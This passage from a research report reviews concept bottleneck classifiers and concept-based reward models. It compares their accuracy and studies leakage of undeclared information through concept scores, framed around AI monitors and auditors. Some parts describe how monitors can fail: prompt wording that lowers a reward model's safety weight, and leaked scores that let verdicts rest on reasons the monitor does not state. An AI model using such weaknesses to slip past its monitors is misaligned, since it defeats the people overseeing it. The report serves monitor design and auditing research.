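The correction step uses the true label of each training text. If ChatGPT proposed a concept for one category, the step sets that concept's target score to zero for every text in the other categories. Suppose "mentions a stadium" came from the Sports list and a Business article reports the sale of a stadium. The article's target becomes zero, although it mentions a stadium. The true label is not available for new texts, but by then the layer has learned scores that partly encode the category. The 4.4-point gain may come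 from this label leakage, so it is weak evidence that the named concepts are sufficient.

Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, checked whether concept scores like these match their names. They reran the 2024 system on DBpedia with a larger language model, and the system classified 99.4% of entries correctly, the same as the unrestricted model. But its concept scores agreed poorly with a language model's concept labels, with an F1 score of 42 out of 100. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found. They had to convert graded scores to yes or no for this test, which may have made the scores look worse than they were.

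Their own method, CT-CBM, needs far fewer concepts. On AG News it chose 12 of 41 listed concepts and got 90.6% right, against 91.0% for a fine-tuned BERT, another small language model. It was slightly more accurate than BERT on DBpedia, legal provisions and film synopses, using 13 to 18 concepts for each.

A short list of concepts can easily capture topic labels because the concepts nearly restate them. For example, one AG News concept is "Financial terms related to money", which is nearly the same as the label "Business". It is much harder to tell from a dozen such properties whether an assistant hid an action from its user.

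### Labels that are harder to describe

Bhan and colleagues found that accuracy on medical abstracts fell from 62.7% with BERT to 56.7% with CT-CBM, which used 15 concepts. An older method that used all 57 available concepts also got 56.7%.

Poor scoring probably explains part of this loss. When Bhan and colleagues replaced BERT with the larger DeBERTa, using the same candidate list, CT-CBM's F1 for detecting concepts rose from 62 to 77 and the accuracy gap shrank from 6.0 points to 2.6. The remaining gap could come from missing concepts, leftover scoring errors, or both.

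Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, tested a list of about 240 adjectives, such as "degrading", "sarcastic" and "conciliatory", that social scientists had chosen to describe hate speech and replies to it. The open model Llama 3.1 8B gave the probability that each adjective described a post. A small neural network then adjusted the weight of each adjective and predicted the label.

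The table gives macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The last column shows scores for XLM-RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned on the full text.

| Task | Adjectives, fixed weights | Adjectives, adjustable weights | Adjectives plus full text | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts in German | 0.777 | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.786 |
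| Overt or covert trolling | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.685 | 0.680 |
| Hate speech, counter speech or neutral | 0.577 | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Seven kinds of reply to hate speech | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.714 | 0.746 |
| Counter speech or not | 0.723 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.781 |
| Mean | 0.670 | 0.685 | 0.696 | 0.713 |

The average loss of 2.8 points comes mostly from the task with seven kinds of reply, where the adjectives lost 11.6 points. Adjectives describe a reply's tone better than what it does, and the seven kinds include stating facts, asking a question, making a joke and pointing out hypocrisy.

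A small user study supports this explanation. Fifteen colleagues of the researchers judged the five adjectives that contributed most to each prediction. They called about 12% of these adjectives irrelevant for replies that denounced hate speech or stated facts, but 43% for jokes and 45% for questions. The list includes "humorous" and "questioning", so inaccurate scoring may also contribute. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues noticed that the adjectives Llama assigned to a reply sometimes described the earlier post instead.

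Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, reverse the usual order by naming the concepts after training. Their model learns a limited set of internal features, with penalties for using many at once and for learning duplicates. Two language models then generate candidate names for each feature from the phrases and examples that activate it, and a third selects one.

On a task with 28 emotion labels, this model's macro-F1 was 0.459, against 0.523 for fine-tuned RoBERTa, and the gap was largest for rare emotions. The same architecture without the penalties scored 0.451, so the penalties did not cause the gap. Starting from a model that had already learned the task raised the score to 0.509. The gap was much smaller on toxic comments, where F1 for the main label was 0.708 against 0.716. On AG News, it was 0.4 points.

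Despite the lost accuracy, developers benefited from being able to reweight the learned features. Ranjbar and colleagues did this in the toxicity model and nearly halved the effect of swapping one identity term for another, while F1 fell by about one point.

These results measure how much accuracy is lost when a prediction has to pass through a limited set of features, which is different from the accuracy lost by using a list that people wrote. Training chose features that were useful for the task, and no policy team had to think of them beforehand. If a feature's name covered only half of what the feature responds to, accuracy would stay the same, but the name would mislead an auditor.

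### Searching for concepts automatically

Designers who do not know which concepts matter can have a language model search for ones that predict the outcome. CT-CBM does a simple version of this by ranking candidates by how much they influence an existing classifier and how easy they are to detect. BC-LLM (Feng et al., 2024) is a more thorough method.

The search starts with a short list of concepts, often four to ten. The program removes one and takes a random half of the data. In that half, it finds the phrases that best predict the outcome given the remaining concepts. If the phrases include "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", the language model might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" as a replacement. The language model scores every text on the new question, and the program uses the other half of the data to decide whether to keep it. In the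 basic version of the method,

probability of accepting the new concept = min(1, L_new / L_old)

where L is the probability that a list assigns to the outcomes in the second half, after fitting its weights on the first. A replacement that makes those outcomes more likely always gets in. One that makes them only 0.4 times as likely gets in 40% of the time, which helps the search avoid getting stuck on a mediocre list. The program goes through the whole list about five times.

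Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the search settles on the lists that predict best for their length, even if the language model makes poor suggestions. But the best list of four concepts may still be far from complete. The method also averages the predictions of the lists it visits, so an auditor has to read several short rules instead of one.

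One simulation generated outcomes from five facts in real clinical notes, such as whether the patient smoked. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the five true concepts from the start. This shows that its search can find the concepts when a short, complete list exists, which is rare for real outcomes.

BC-LLM added four concepts from clinical notes to a hospital's existing model for predicting which heart failure patients would be readmitted. GPT-4o scored the notes for these concepts, and a logistic regression combined the scores with the hospital model's risk estimate. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random readmitted patient above a random one who was not readmitted. BC-LLM's AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.60 for the hospital's model alone and 0.59 for two other concept methods. With only 500 test patients, the confidence intervals of the concept methods overlapped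 considerably.

The only unrestricted text model in that comparison counted words and ignored their order. Its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. No language model predicted readmission directly from the notes, so the experiment ranks concept methods but doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using a concept list.

The paper's claim to have beaten a black-box model comes from bird photographs, where BC-LLM got 68.0% right and an image network got 66.4%, again with overlapping intervals. The researchers retrained only the network's last layer, and the network overfitted their small datasets. A short concept list protects against overfitting, which is useful when labels are scarce, but more data would probably reduce this advantage.

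Four clinicians rated BC-LLM's concepts as more predictive than those from the other methods, which is reassuring in medicine. But searching for concepts that predict the outcome also has a risk for oversight. If the outcome is a moderator's past decision, the search will find whatever predicted that decision, including prejudice. People could at least see a concept such as "mentions a nationality" on the list and remove it.

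Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues show that a concept list can give good accuracy without naming the right properties. They had GPT-4o generate its own list of 321 adjectives, which contained only 24% of the experts' adjectives, even counting synonyms as matches. Using this list instead of the experts' lowered macro-F1 by just 0.3 points on offensive German posts and 1.9 points on counter speech. Random subsets of about 100 of the experts' adjectives also did nearly as well as the full set. Because the adjectives are so redundant, correcting a single one will seldom change a verdict.

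The next table gives the main details of these comparisons.

| Study | Task | Concepts and who named them | Source of scores | Rule | Concept model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* | News topics | 216, by ChatGPT | Layer trained on text similarity | Sparse weighted sum | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Bhan and colleagues | News topics | 12, from a partly model-written list | Layer trained on a model's labels | Sparse weighted sum | 90.6% | 91.0% |
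| Bhan and colleagues | Medical abstracts | 15, from a partly model-written list | Layer trained on a model's labels | Sparse weighted sum | 56.7% | 62.7% |
| Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues | Hate and counter speech | About 240, by social scientists | Llama 3.1 | Small network with adjustable weights | 0.685 F1 | 0.713 F1 |
| Ranjbar and colleagues | 28 emotions | Learned, then named by language models | Features inside the classifier | Weights that vary by text | 0.459 F1 | 0.523 F1 |
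| Feng and colleagues | Hospital readmission | 4, by a language model's search | GPT-4o | Logistic regression | 0.64 AUC | 0.52 AUC (word counts) |

### Information that bypasses the list

The fourth column of the hate-speech table shows a system with a side channel, which gives the final predictor information from outside the concept list. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues combined the adjective scores with another language model's representation of the whole text. This raised the average by 1.1 points, and they conclude that the full text adds very little to the adjective scores.

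The adjectives seem nearly sufficient for some tasks and clearly insufficient for others, a difference that the average hides. The text raised the score by 8.4 points for the seven kinds of reply, where the adjectives had lost the most, and by 2.4 points for counter speech. It slightly lowered the score on the other three tasks.

CT-CBM uses a similar side channel only during training, as a test of whether the list is complete. The program trains one version with the channel and one without, and keeps adding concepts until

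accuracy without the channel ≥ 0.95 × accuracy with the channel

It then removes the channel, so the reported accuracies come from concepts alone. But its test for a complete list is lenient. If the version with the channel gets 90% right, a list that gets 85.5% counts as complete. That loss of 4.5 points is larger than most of the losses in the table above. This leniency may be why the search stopped at 15 concepts on medical abstracts.

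### Reward models built from concepts

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early concept-based version, ArmoRM. It predicts 19 ratings for each answer, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small network called a gate sets their weights based on the prompt.

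ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The conventional reward model it was built on scored 83.6. The largest gains were about 11 points on reasoning and 12 on difficult chat questions, while the score for ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9.

Naming the concepts probably didn't cause this improvement. ArmoRM received further training on ratings from 8 datasets and preferences from 10. The conventional model it started from did not, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of naming the concepts from that of the extra training. The result does show that a reward model with named parts could be competitive in 2024.

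Laguna and colleagues criticize ArmoRM because some of its concepts repeat each other, its ratings are unevenly spread across datasets, and nobody tested whether its concept scores were accurate. Their own 2025 model uses ten concepts. GPT-4o provided the labels by comparing pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and judging which answer was better on each concept. They found that carefully choosing which labels to request made the model's concept scores improve faster, with little effect on how well it predicted preferences.

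That study cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by using a concept list, because the researchers calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of the ten concept labels. No preference could depend on anything outside the list. For example, the data could not include a preference for an answer because it was funny. The study also did not include a conventional reward model for comparison.

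*JudgeProfile* (2026) gives some evidence that concept lists are incomplete in practice. It reports that model judges that agree on the measured attributes still disagree on which answer is better. The list could be missing an attribute, or the judges could be giving the same attributes different weights. Researchers could test between these explanations by fitting separate weights for each judge and seeing how much disagreement remains.

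### Weights that change with the prompt

Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights are too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and hardly at all when a student asks for help with algebra. Both reward models therefore compute

reward = g₁(x)s₁ + g₂(x)s₂ + … + gₖ(x)sₖ

where x is the prompt, each s is a concept score for the answer, and each g(x) is a weight that a network chooses for that prompt.

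Suppose answer A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, and answer B scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A wins by 0.82 to 0.66. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, B wins by 0.81 to 0.62. An auditor can check the arithmetic in either case, but the concept scores don't show why the network chose those weights, so she can't predict from the scores alone which answer will win on a new prompt.

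Weights that change with the prompt also make corrections less predictable. If the auditor raises A's safety score from 0.5 to 0.9, A's total rises by 0.08 with the first weights and by 0.28 with the second. Users write the prompts, so they might find wording that lowers the weight on safety. Reading the rule wouldn't reveal such wording, though developers could look for it by testing many prompts.

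These weights depend only on the prompt, so the gate always gives two answers to the same prompt the same weights and cannot favor one because of its text. The hate-speech model instead computes each adjective's weight from the scores of all the adjectives, using a table of roughly 240 by 240 numbers. This adds no information from outside the list, but raising the score for "sarcastic" can change how much "insulting" counts.

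Wang and colleagues noticed that most of ArmoRM's ratings rise with the length of an answer, so they subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one. The complete formula can therefore take points away for length even though the gate's weights are never negative, and an auditor who looked only at the weights would miss this.

Neither reward-model paper reports how much fixed weights would reduce accuracy, but the hate-speech study gives an indication. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also fitted an ordinary logistic regression, which has fixed weights, to the same Llama scores. Its mean macro-F1 was 0.670, against 0.685 for the network with adjustable weights. A loss of 1.5 points seems reasonable in exchange for a rule that people can read in advance. A compromise would be to publish one set of weights for each broad type of prompt.

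### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A concept model and the unrestricted model it is compared with should be trained on the same labeled texts and tested on the same test set. On AG News, the fine-tuned unrestricted model got 91.0% right in one study and 95.1% in another. That difference is larger than the accuracy lost by using concepts in either study, so comparing one paper's concept model with another paper's unrestricted model would not measure that loss.

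The unrestricted model should also be as capable as the rater. In the hate-speech study, an 8-billion-parameter model scored the adjectives, while the best comparison model had about 560 million parameters, so the 2.8-point gap may understate the accuracy lost by using a concept list. Llama 3.1 did much worse than the adjective system when it classified the posts directly, with a mean macro-F1 of about 0.42. But that comparison favors the adjective system, which was trained on thousands of labeled posts, while Llama was given none. A better test would fine-tune Llama on the same posts.

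None of these studies uses a leading 2026 model as both the rater and the unrestricted judge. A stronger model would score concepts more accurately, but it would also make better use of information the list leaves out, so the accuracy gap could narrow or widen.

Researchers should also separate the accuracy lost to the list itself from the accuracy lost to bad scores, by substituting the correct concept values. When Bhan and colleagues did this for AG News, accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.8%, above the unrestricted model's 91.0%, so the small loss on that task was apparently due to scoring errors. The same test would be more informative on medical abstracts. The outcome labels have to come from somewhere other than the concepts, or the list will look complete whatever it contains.

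Average accuracy can hide errors on the rare cases that matter most for monitoring, so a comparison should not rely on it. The emotion model lost most on rare labels, and an insurance study discussed later in this report found a loss of 7.34% in a working setting. A useful comparison would set both systems to raise the same number of false alarms and count how many violations each one misses.

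## Probing experiments: do concept scores carry undeclared information?

When a concept model is as accurate as an unrestricted one, its list of concepts may be sufficient, or its scores may be leaking information that the concepts' names do not cover. Researchers cannot tell which from accuracy alone, so they have probed the scores directly, for example by choosing concepts that should be useless for a task and checking whether their scores predict the outcome anyway.

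Most of these experiments use image models trained for the purpose, and none uses a prompted language model as the rater. The amounts of leakage they found are not estimates of leakage in oversight systems, but several of the mechanisms probably apply to those systems too.

### A definition and an example

Let y be the outcome, c the yes-or-no answers for the concepts, and ĉ the soft scores. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

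I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ, c)

This is how much the soft scores reduce the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who already has the yes-or-no answers.

Suppose 50 harmful and 50 harmless conversations all contain a request for a password. The rater scores "asks for a password" at 0.62 in every harmful conversation and 0.58 in every harmless one, perhaps because a threatening tone raises the score slightly. Rounded to yes or no, every score becomes a yes, which leaves even odds that a given conversation is harmful, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The soft scores remove that uncertainty completely, so they carry 1 bit about the outcome that the hard scores don't, and all of it is leakage.

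A developer who fits a rule to these scores might end up with

total = 100 × score − 60

and flag any conversation with a positive total. Harmful conversations get 2 and harmless ones get −2, so the rule makes no mistakes. It appears to depend only on password requests, and an auditor who opens a flagged conversation will find one. The trouble starts when she corrects a score. She can see that the request is there, so she enters 1 and the total becomes 40. If she did this for all 100 conversations, the system would flag every one, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 50% even though all her corrections were right.

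Measured leakage can depend on whether c is a person's answer or the rater's own score rounded to yes or no. In the example the two agree. But they could differ if the rater answers yes to "hides an action" whenever a transcript seems suspicious, whether or not anything was hidden. A hard score has zero leakage by construction when measured against the rater's own rounded answers, so only a comparison with people's answers would reveal the problem.

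Leakage above zero also doesn't prove that a score is misleading. For example, scammers may hint at a password request, while honest staff ask directly. A score of 0.6 could then reflect real doubt about whether the concept is present, and that doubt would help predict harm.

### Leakage about the outcome and about other concepts

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separate two kinds of leakage. In the first, a score reveals more about the outcome than the true concept does. For concept i, their measure is

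outcome leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the password example this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

In the second kind, two scores reveal more about each other than the true concepts do. Suppose password requests and urgent language are unrelated in a set of conversations, but the rater's scores for them rise and fall together. The measure again subtracts the true relationship from the one in the scores:

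leakage between concepts = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Outcome leakage means that the stated reason for a verdict may not be the real one. An auditor may also find that leakage between concepts makes her corrections incomplete. If she lowers the score for urgency, for example, the password score still reflects the urgent language and adds points for it.

### Early demonstrations

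Koh and colleagues described three ways to train a concept model. In joint training, the concept predictor and the rule learn together. In sequential training, the predictor learns first, and the rule then learns from the predictor's scores. In independent training, the rule learns from the correct concept values and receives predicted scores only once the model is in use.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested all three on knee x-rays, giving each model only one of the ten medical concepts. The correct value of a single concept predicted the severity of arthritis poorly, with an error of 0.59 to 0.80 depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, and the best came close to the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten concepts. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same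 as with the correct values. The joint models' single concept scores evidently carried other information about the x-ray.

Joint training encourages leakage, because extra information in the concept scores reduces the error in the final grade. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also happens without that incentive. Their task was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false. They trained the concept predictor first, without the odd-or-even labels. A second network then learned the task from the predictor's probabilities and got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

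This works because the probability of "is a 4" depends on how much a digit looks like a 4. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the score carries some information about which digit it is, even when it is not a 4. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) named the task ParityMNIST and repeated it with 3s and 4s as the missing digits. Accuracy was 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with hard scores.

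In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, an incomplete concept list made the leakage worse. The outcome was "yes" when at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two concepts agree half the time, which determines the outcome. Otherwise the third number decides it, and a model that knows only the correct values of the two concepts has to guess, so its accuracy can be at most 75%. A jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores also helped predict the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no information.

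Margeloiu and colleagues studied which parts of an image affected a concept score, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a prediction most. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the legs, even in independently trained models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise found that models could score a bill's length without the bill being visible. This evidence is weaker because saliency maps can be unreliable, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge. A plausible explanation for the results is that every photograph of a species in this dataset has the same concept labels, so a model can recognize the species from any part of the bird and infer the concept labels from the species.

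### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage with two classifiers. One predicts the outcome from the correct concept values alone, and the other also gets the soft scores. Each classifier's average log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, estimates one of the two entropies, so the difference between the losses estimates the leakage.

They tested this on artificial data with 30 levels of built-in leakage, 500 to 10,000 cases and 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount of leakage, most reliably when the classifier was XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Some estimates were negative, although the true amount cannot be, and random forests often produced these. In jointly trained models, measured leakage fell as training put more weight on predicting the concepts correctly. They did not test the measure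 on real data.

The method needs only scores and labels, so a developer could use it on a prompted rater. People would label a sample of transcripts for each concept and for the outcome. The developer would then fit the two classifiers on part of the sample and compare them on the rest. Labeling mistakes could inflate the leakage estimate. If a moderator overlooked a password request that the rater detected, the soft score would improve the prediction for a legitimate reason, but that improvement would be part of the leakage estimate.

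Parisini and colleagues tested their two measures on models trained with artificial data, bird photographs and images of skin lesions. Ordinary accuracy figures were little help in detecting leakage. Two of the models got every concept and every outcome right. But when the researchers replaced all the soft scores with the correct zeros and ones, one model was as accurate as a rule trained directly on the correct values, and the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than that rule. As with the password rule, the second model's answers were right on every concept, but its rule depended on the exact decimals.

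They call this shortfall after full correction the intervention score. It correlated with outcome leakage in all eight test settings, with coefficients from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for one artificial dataset. Leakage between concepts was usually a weaker predictor. The leakage measures are useful for comparing models, but correlations of this size leave much of the shortfall unexplained.

The tests also suggest two causes of leakage. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed concepts from the list. It was also higher in 7 of 9 comparisons when the outcome depended on combinations of concepts that a weighted sum could not represent, since a jointly trained model can compensate for an overly simple rule by changing its scores. A weighted sum is easy to read, but using one in a jointly trained model can therefore make the scores less trustworthy.

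### Why ordinary training leaves extra information in

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega argue that ordinary training does not impose a bottleneck on these models. Training requires each internal score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but does not prevent it from containing other information. In principle, one score could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement.

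A proposed penalty pulls each concept's internal score, which is on an unbounded scale, toward +3 when the concept is present and toward −3 when it is absent. If the penalty succeeds completely, all cases with the same concept value get the same score apart from random noise, so the score can carry no other information.

To measure leakage, the researchers left known properties of the images off the concept list and trained classifiers to recover them from the concept scores. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about those properties the scores removed, beyond what the concepts explained. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain simple pictures, and the other three datasets contain photographs.

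| Dataset and task | Undeclared information, ordinary training | Undeclared information, strongest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, object shape | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D, object shape | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ten image categories | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB, bird species | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
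| AwA2, animal class | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the photographs, ordinary concept models kept almost as much undeclared information as models trained with no concepts, which kept 19.8%, 3.8% and 1.5%. The scores also contained information about properties irrelevant to the task, such as an object's orientation, so some information stays because nothing removes it.

The first two rows are the most worrying for oversight. Their concepts carry little information about an object's shape, yet the ordinary models were almost always right, so nearly all of that accuracy came from leakage. On Shapes3D, a mild penalty cut the undeclared information to 2.5%, and accuracy was still 100%. A stronger penalty cut the undeclared information to 0.2%, and accuracy fell to 32.2%. A rule can therefore rely almost entirely on leaked information even when average leakage is small.

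On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty reduced accuracy by 3.3 points and removed hardly any undeclared information. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that success on varied images depends on the capacity of the underlying network.

### Other remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no. This would remove the information the password rule relies on, and it reduced accuracy on ParityMNIST to chance. But rounding also discards real uncertainty. In one of Lockhart and colleagues' artificial datasets, the concept was impossible to determine in every case from one class, so uncertainty identified that class. Accuracy was 99.7% with unrounded scores and 51.9% with rounded ones.

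Lockhart and colleagues recovered most of this difference by running the concept predictor repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, rounding each result to yes or no, and averaging the answers. Accuracy on that dataset rose to 95.2%, while accuracy on ParityMNIST stayed at 50.2%, about chance, so the averaged scores preserved the predictor's uncertainty without leaking undeclared information.

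Doing the same with a prompted rater, by asking it the same question many times, can bring back the soft score. If the answers are random draws from the model's own probabilities, the share of yeses approaches the probability of "Yes", which is the soft score. More votes would then leak more information, since five could barely distinguish 0.62 from 0.58 but several hundred could.

Hard scores can still carry undeclared information. The cutoff has to be set without looking at outcomes, because a cutoff of 0.6 in the password example would turn the leaked difference into a hard answer that separates the cases perfectly. A rater can also answer a different question from the one asked, like the rater that says yes to "hides an action" for anything suspicious.

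A long list of concepts can carry undeclared information even if every yes-or-no answer is correct. Mahinpei and colleagues invented meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible images and recording which side each image fell on. They then used these concepts to tell odd from even among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. One random yes-or-no concept gave 55.8% accuracy, ten gave 73.3% and a hundred gave 78.3%. Soft scores for the same hundred concepts gave 92.4%. Together, the answers roughly identify the image. This may also partly explain why random subsets of about 100 adjectives did nearly as well as the full list in the hate-speech study described earlier. A short list limits how much of this information a fitted rule can use.

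Training the concept predictor separately from the rule helps only if the rule also learns from correct concept values. Independent training met both conditions on the x-rays, and the models' performance stayed close to what one concept could justify. Sequential training also separates the two, but its rule learns from predicted scores and can learn to associate certain decimals with certain outcomes, as it did with the missing digits. However, an independently trained rule cannot adjust to the predictor's mistakes. With all ten x-ray concepts, independent training had a slightly higher error than the other two methods, 0.44 against 0.42.

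Another option is to allow some leakage but show where it happens. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) first fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to the hard concepts. When the tree can't separate the cases any further, they try to split each final group using the soft scores of concepts already on the path to that group. Every case in a group has the same hard answers to those questions, so a successful split must be using extra information. The reduction in uncertainty gives the leakage in bits.

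Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers ended up in the same group. The method separated them by checking whether the predictor gave a solid breast pattern a probability of at least 70%. A reader can see that this check uses the predictor's confidence and can decide whether to allow it. On a small digit task, the method found 15 paths and extended only three of them. The largest leak was 0.23 bits, on a path where accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7%.

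Restricting leakage in this way lowers accuracy. With 45 of the bird concepts, a tree using only hard scores got 46.5% right, the partly soft tree 47.4%, and a tree that could use soft scores everywhere 55.6%. For predicting whether intensive care patients would recover or die, the three trees were much closer, at 81.7%, 82.1% and 83.1%. An unrestricted model reached 84.4% on the birds and 92.7% on the patients, so even unlimited use of soft scores did not make up for the information missing from these concept lists.

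### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs some leakage to stay accurate. He concludes that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, and he defines a benign form of it.

His definition divides what the model passes to the rule into a part for each named concept and a remainder, R. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. First, R must supply the information about Y that the concepts lack, which means that I(Y;R|C) is about equal to I(Y;X|C). Second, each named part must add to the prediction what the true concept would add, so that correcting a concept leaves R unchanged. The password score meets neither condition, because it mixes the concept and the extra information in one number, and correcting the concept erases the extra information.

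To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term to training that measures the model's error after someone has set every concept to its correct value. Under his assumptions, the lowest possible value of this term is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The concept list fixes H(Y|C), so the model can reduce the error only by putting more useful information into the remainder. He suggests that the second condition then tends to follow, because reading a concept from where corrections appear is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. He does not prove this hypothesis about how networks learn.

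His main experiment used 22 of the 112 bird concepts. The leaky model had those 22 scores plus 500 unnamed units. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with almost no leakage. The two models' concept scores were about equally good, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. The leaky model also did better overall as he corrected more concepts.

Corrections had stopped helping several other leaky models on this incomplete list, and the extra training term fixed this. He found broadly similar results on four more datasets. One exception was a model that scored only the named concepts, tested with 9 of 85 animal attributes. It started out more accurate than the model with little leakage, but its accuracy fell as he corrected its scores, because each correction erased leaked information.

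He also compared the models' rules by listing, for each species, the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the leaky model and the one with little leakage shared 4.31 of the five. Two versions of the low-leakage model, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45. A model trained without the extra training term shared only 2.01 with a leaky model.

These experiments refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are less convincing about how much leakage an incomplete concept list requires. Parisini and colleagues trained a small network on the correct values of 22 bird concepts, apparently the same ones, and it was 83.6% accurate. The 47.6% figure must therefore reflect misread concepts or an overly simple rule as well as missing concepts. Better scoring might recover much of the lost accuracy without any leakage.

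A model can also perform well after corrections without using its concepts as their names suggest. Parisini and colleagues studied models that represent each concept with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". On two of five datasets, the list matching the correct answer contained more information about the outcome than the other list. Correcting a concept in such a model improves accuracy partly by switching to the more informative list. This criticism does not apply to Espinosa Zarlenga's main model, which uses a single number for each concept.

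### Is benign leakage acceptable in oversight?

Espinosa Zarlenga judges models mainly by their accuracy and their response to corrections. An auditor also needs the stated reason for a verdict to be the one that actually produced it. Otherwise the verdict may stand even after a user disproves the stated reason, and the auditor can't tell her why.

Suppose a system flags totals above 2.5. In one conversation, the named concepts contribute 1.4 points and the unnamed remainder contributes 1.3, for a total of 2.7. The auditor may be able to confirm that every concept score is correct, but those scores alone would not have triggered the flag. Correcting a password score might lift the flag, which would make that concept look like the whole cause when it was only part of it.

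The bird results suggest this would happen often. On at least 25.7% of the test photographs, the leaky model was right and the other model was wrong, although their concept scores were about equally accurate. The remainder probably made the difference in most of those cases. The overlap in the five largest weights does not rule this out, because 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. His training term also rewards the model for putting as much useful information as possible outside the named concepts.

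Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. The first is impossible if the relevant features are not on the list. But if such a model uses hard scores, the listed scores and the rule completely explain its answer. An auditor can then challenge a mistaken answer by pointing to a wrong score or a missing concept.

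Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the problems that undeclared information in a concept score can cause. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model's score for tumor grade also encodes whether the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

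Whether benign leakage is acceptable depends on how the score is used. If a monitor only chooses which transcripts people will read, the reader supplies the reasons, and the extra accuracy is worth having. But when a verdict must be justified by its stated reasons, the named concepts should be enough by themselves. A developer could show the undeclared information's contribution separately, use it only to request a review, and report how many flags would disappear without it.

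The remainder can also help people improve the concept list. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a large accuracy gap between soft and hard scores as a sign that the concepts need work. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's trees show which groups of cases are affected, so people can read those cases and try to name what is missing.

### Prompted raters with fixed weights

A prompted rater with hand-set weights avoids the worst results in these studies because, as in independent training, nobody trains the rater together with the rule or fits the rule to the rater's exact decimal scores.

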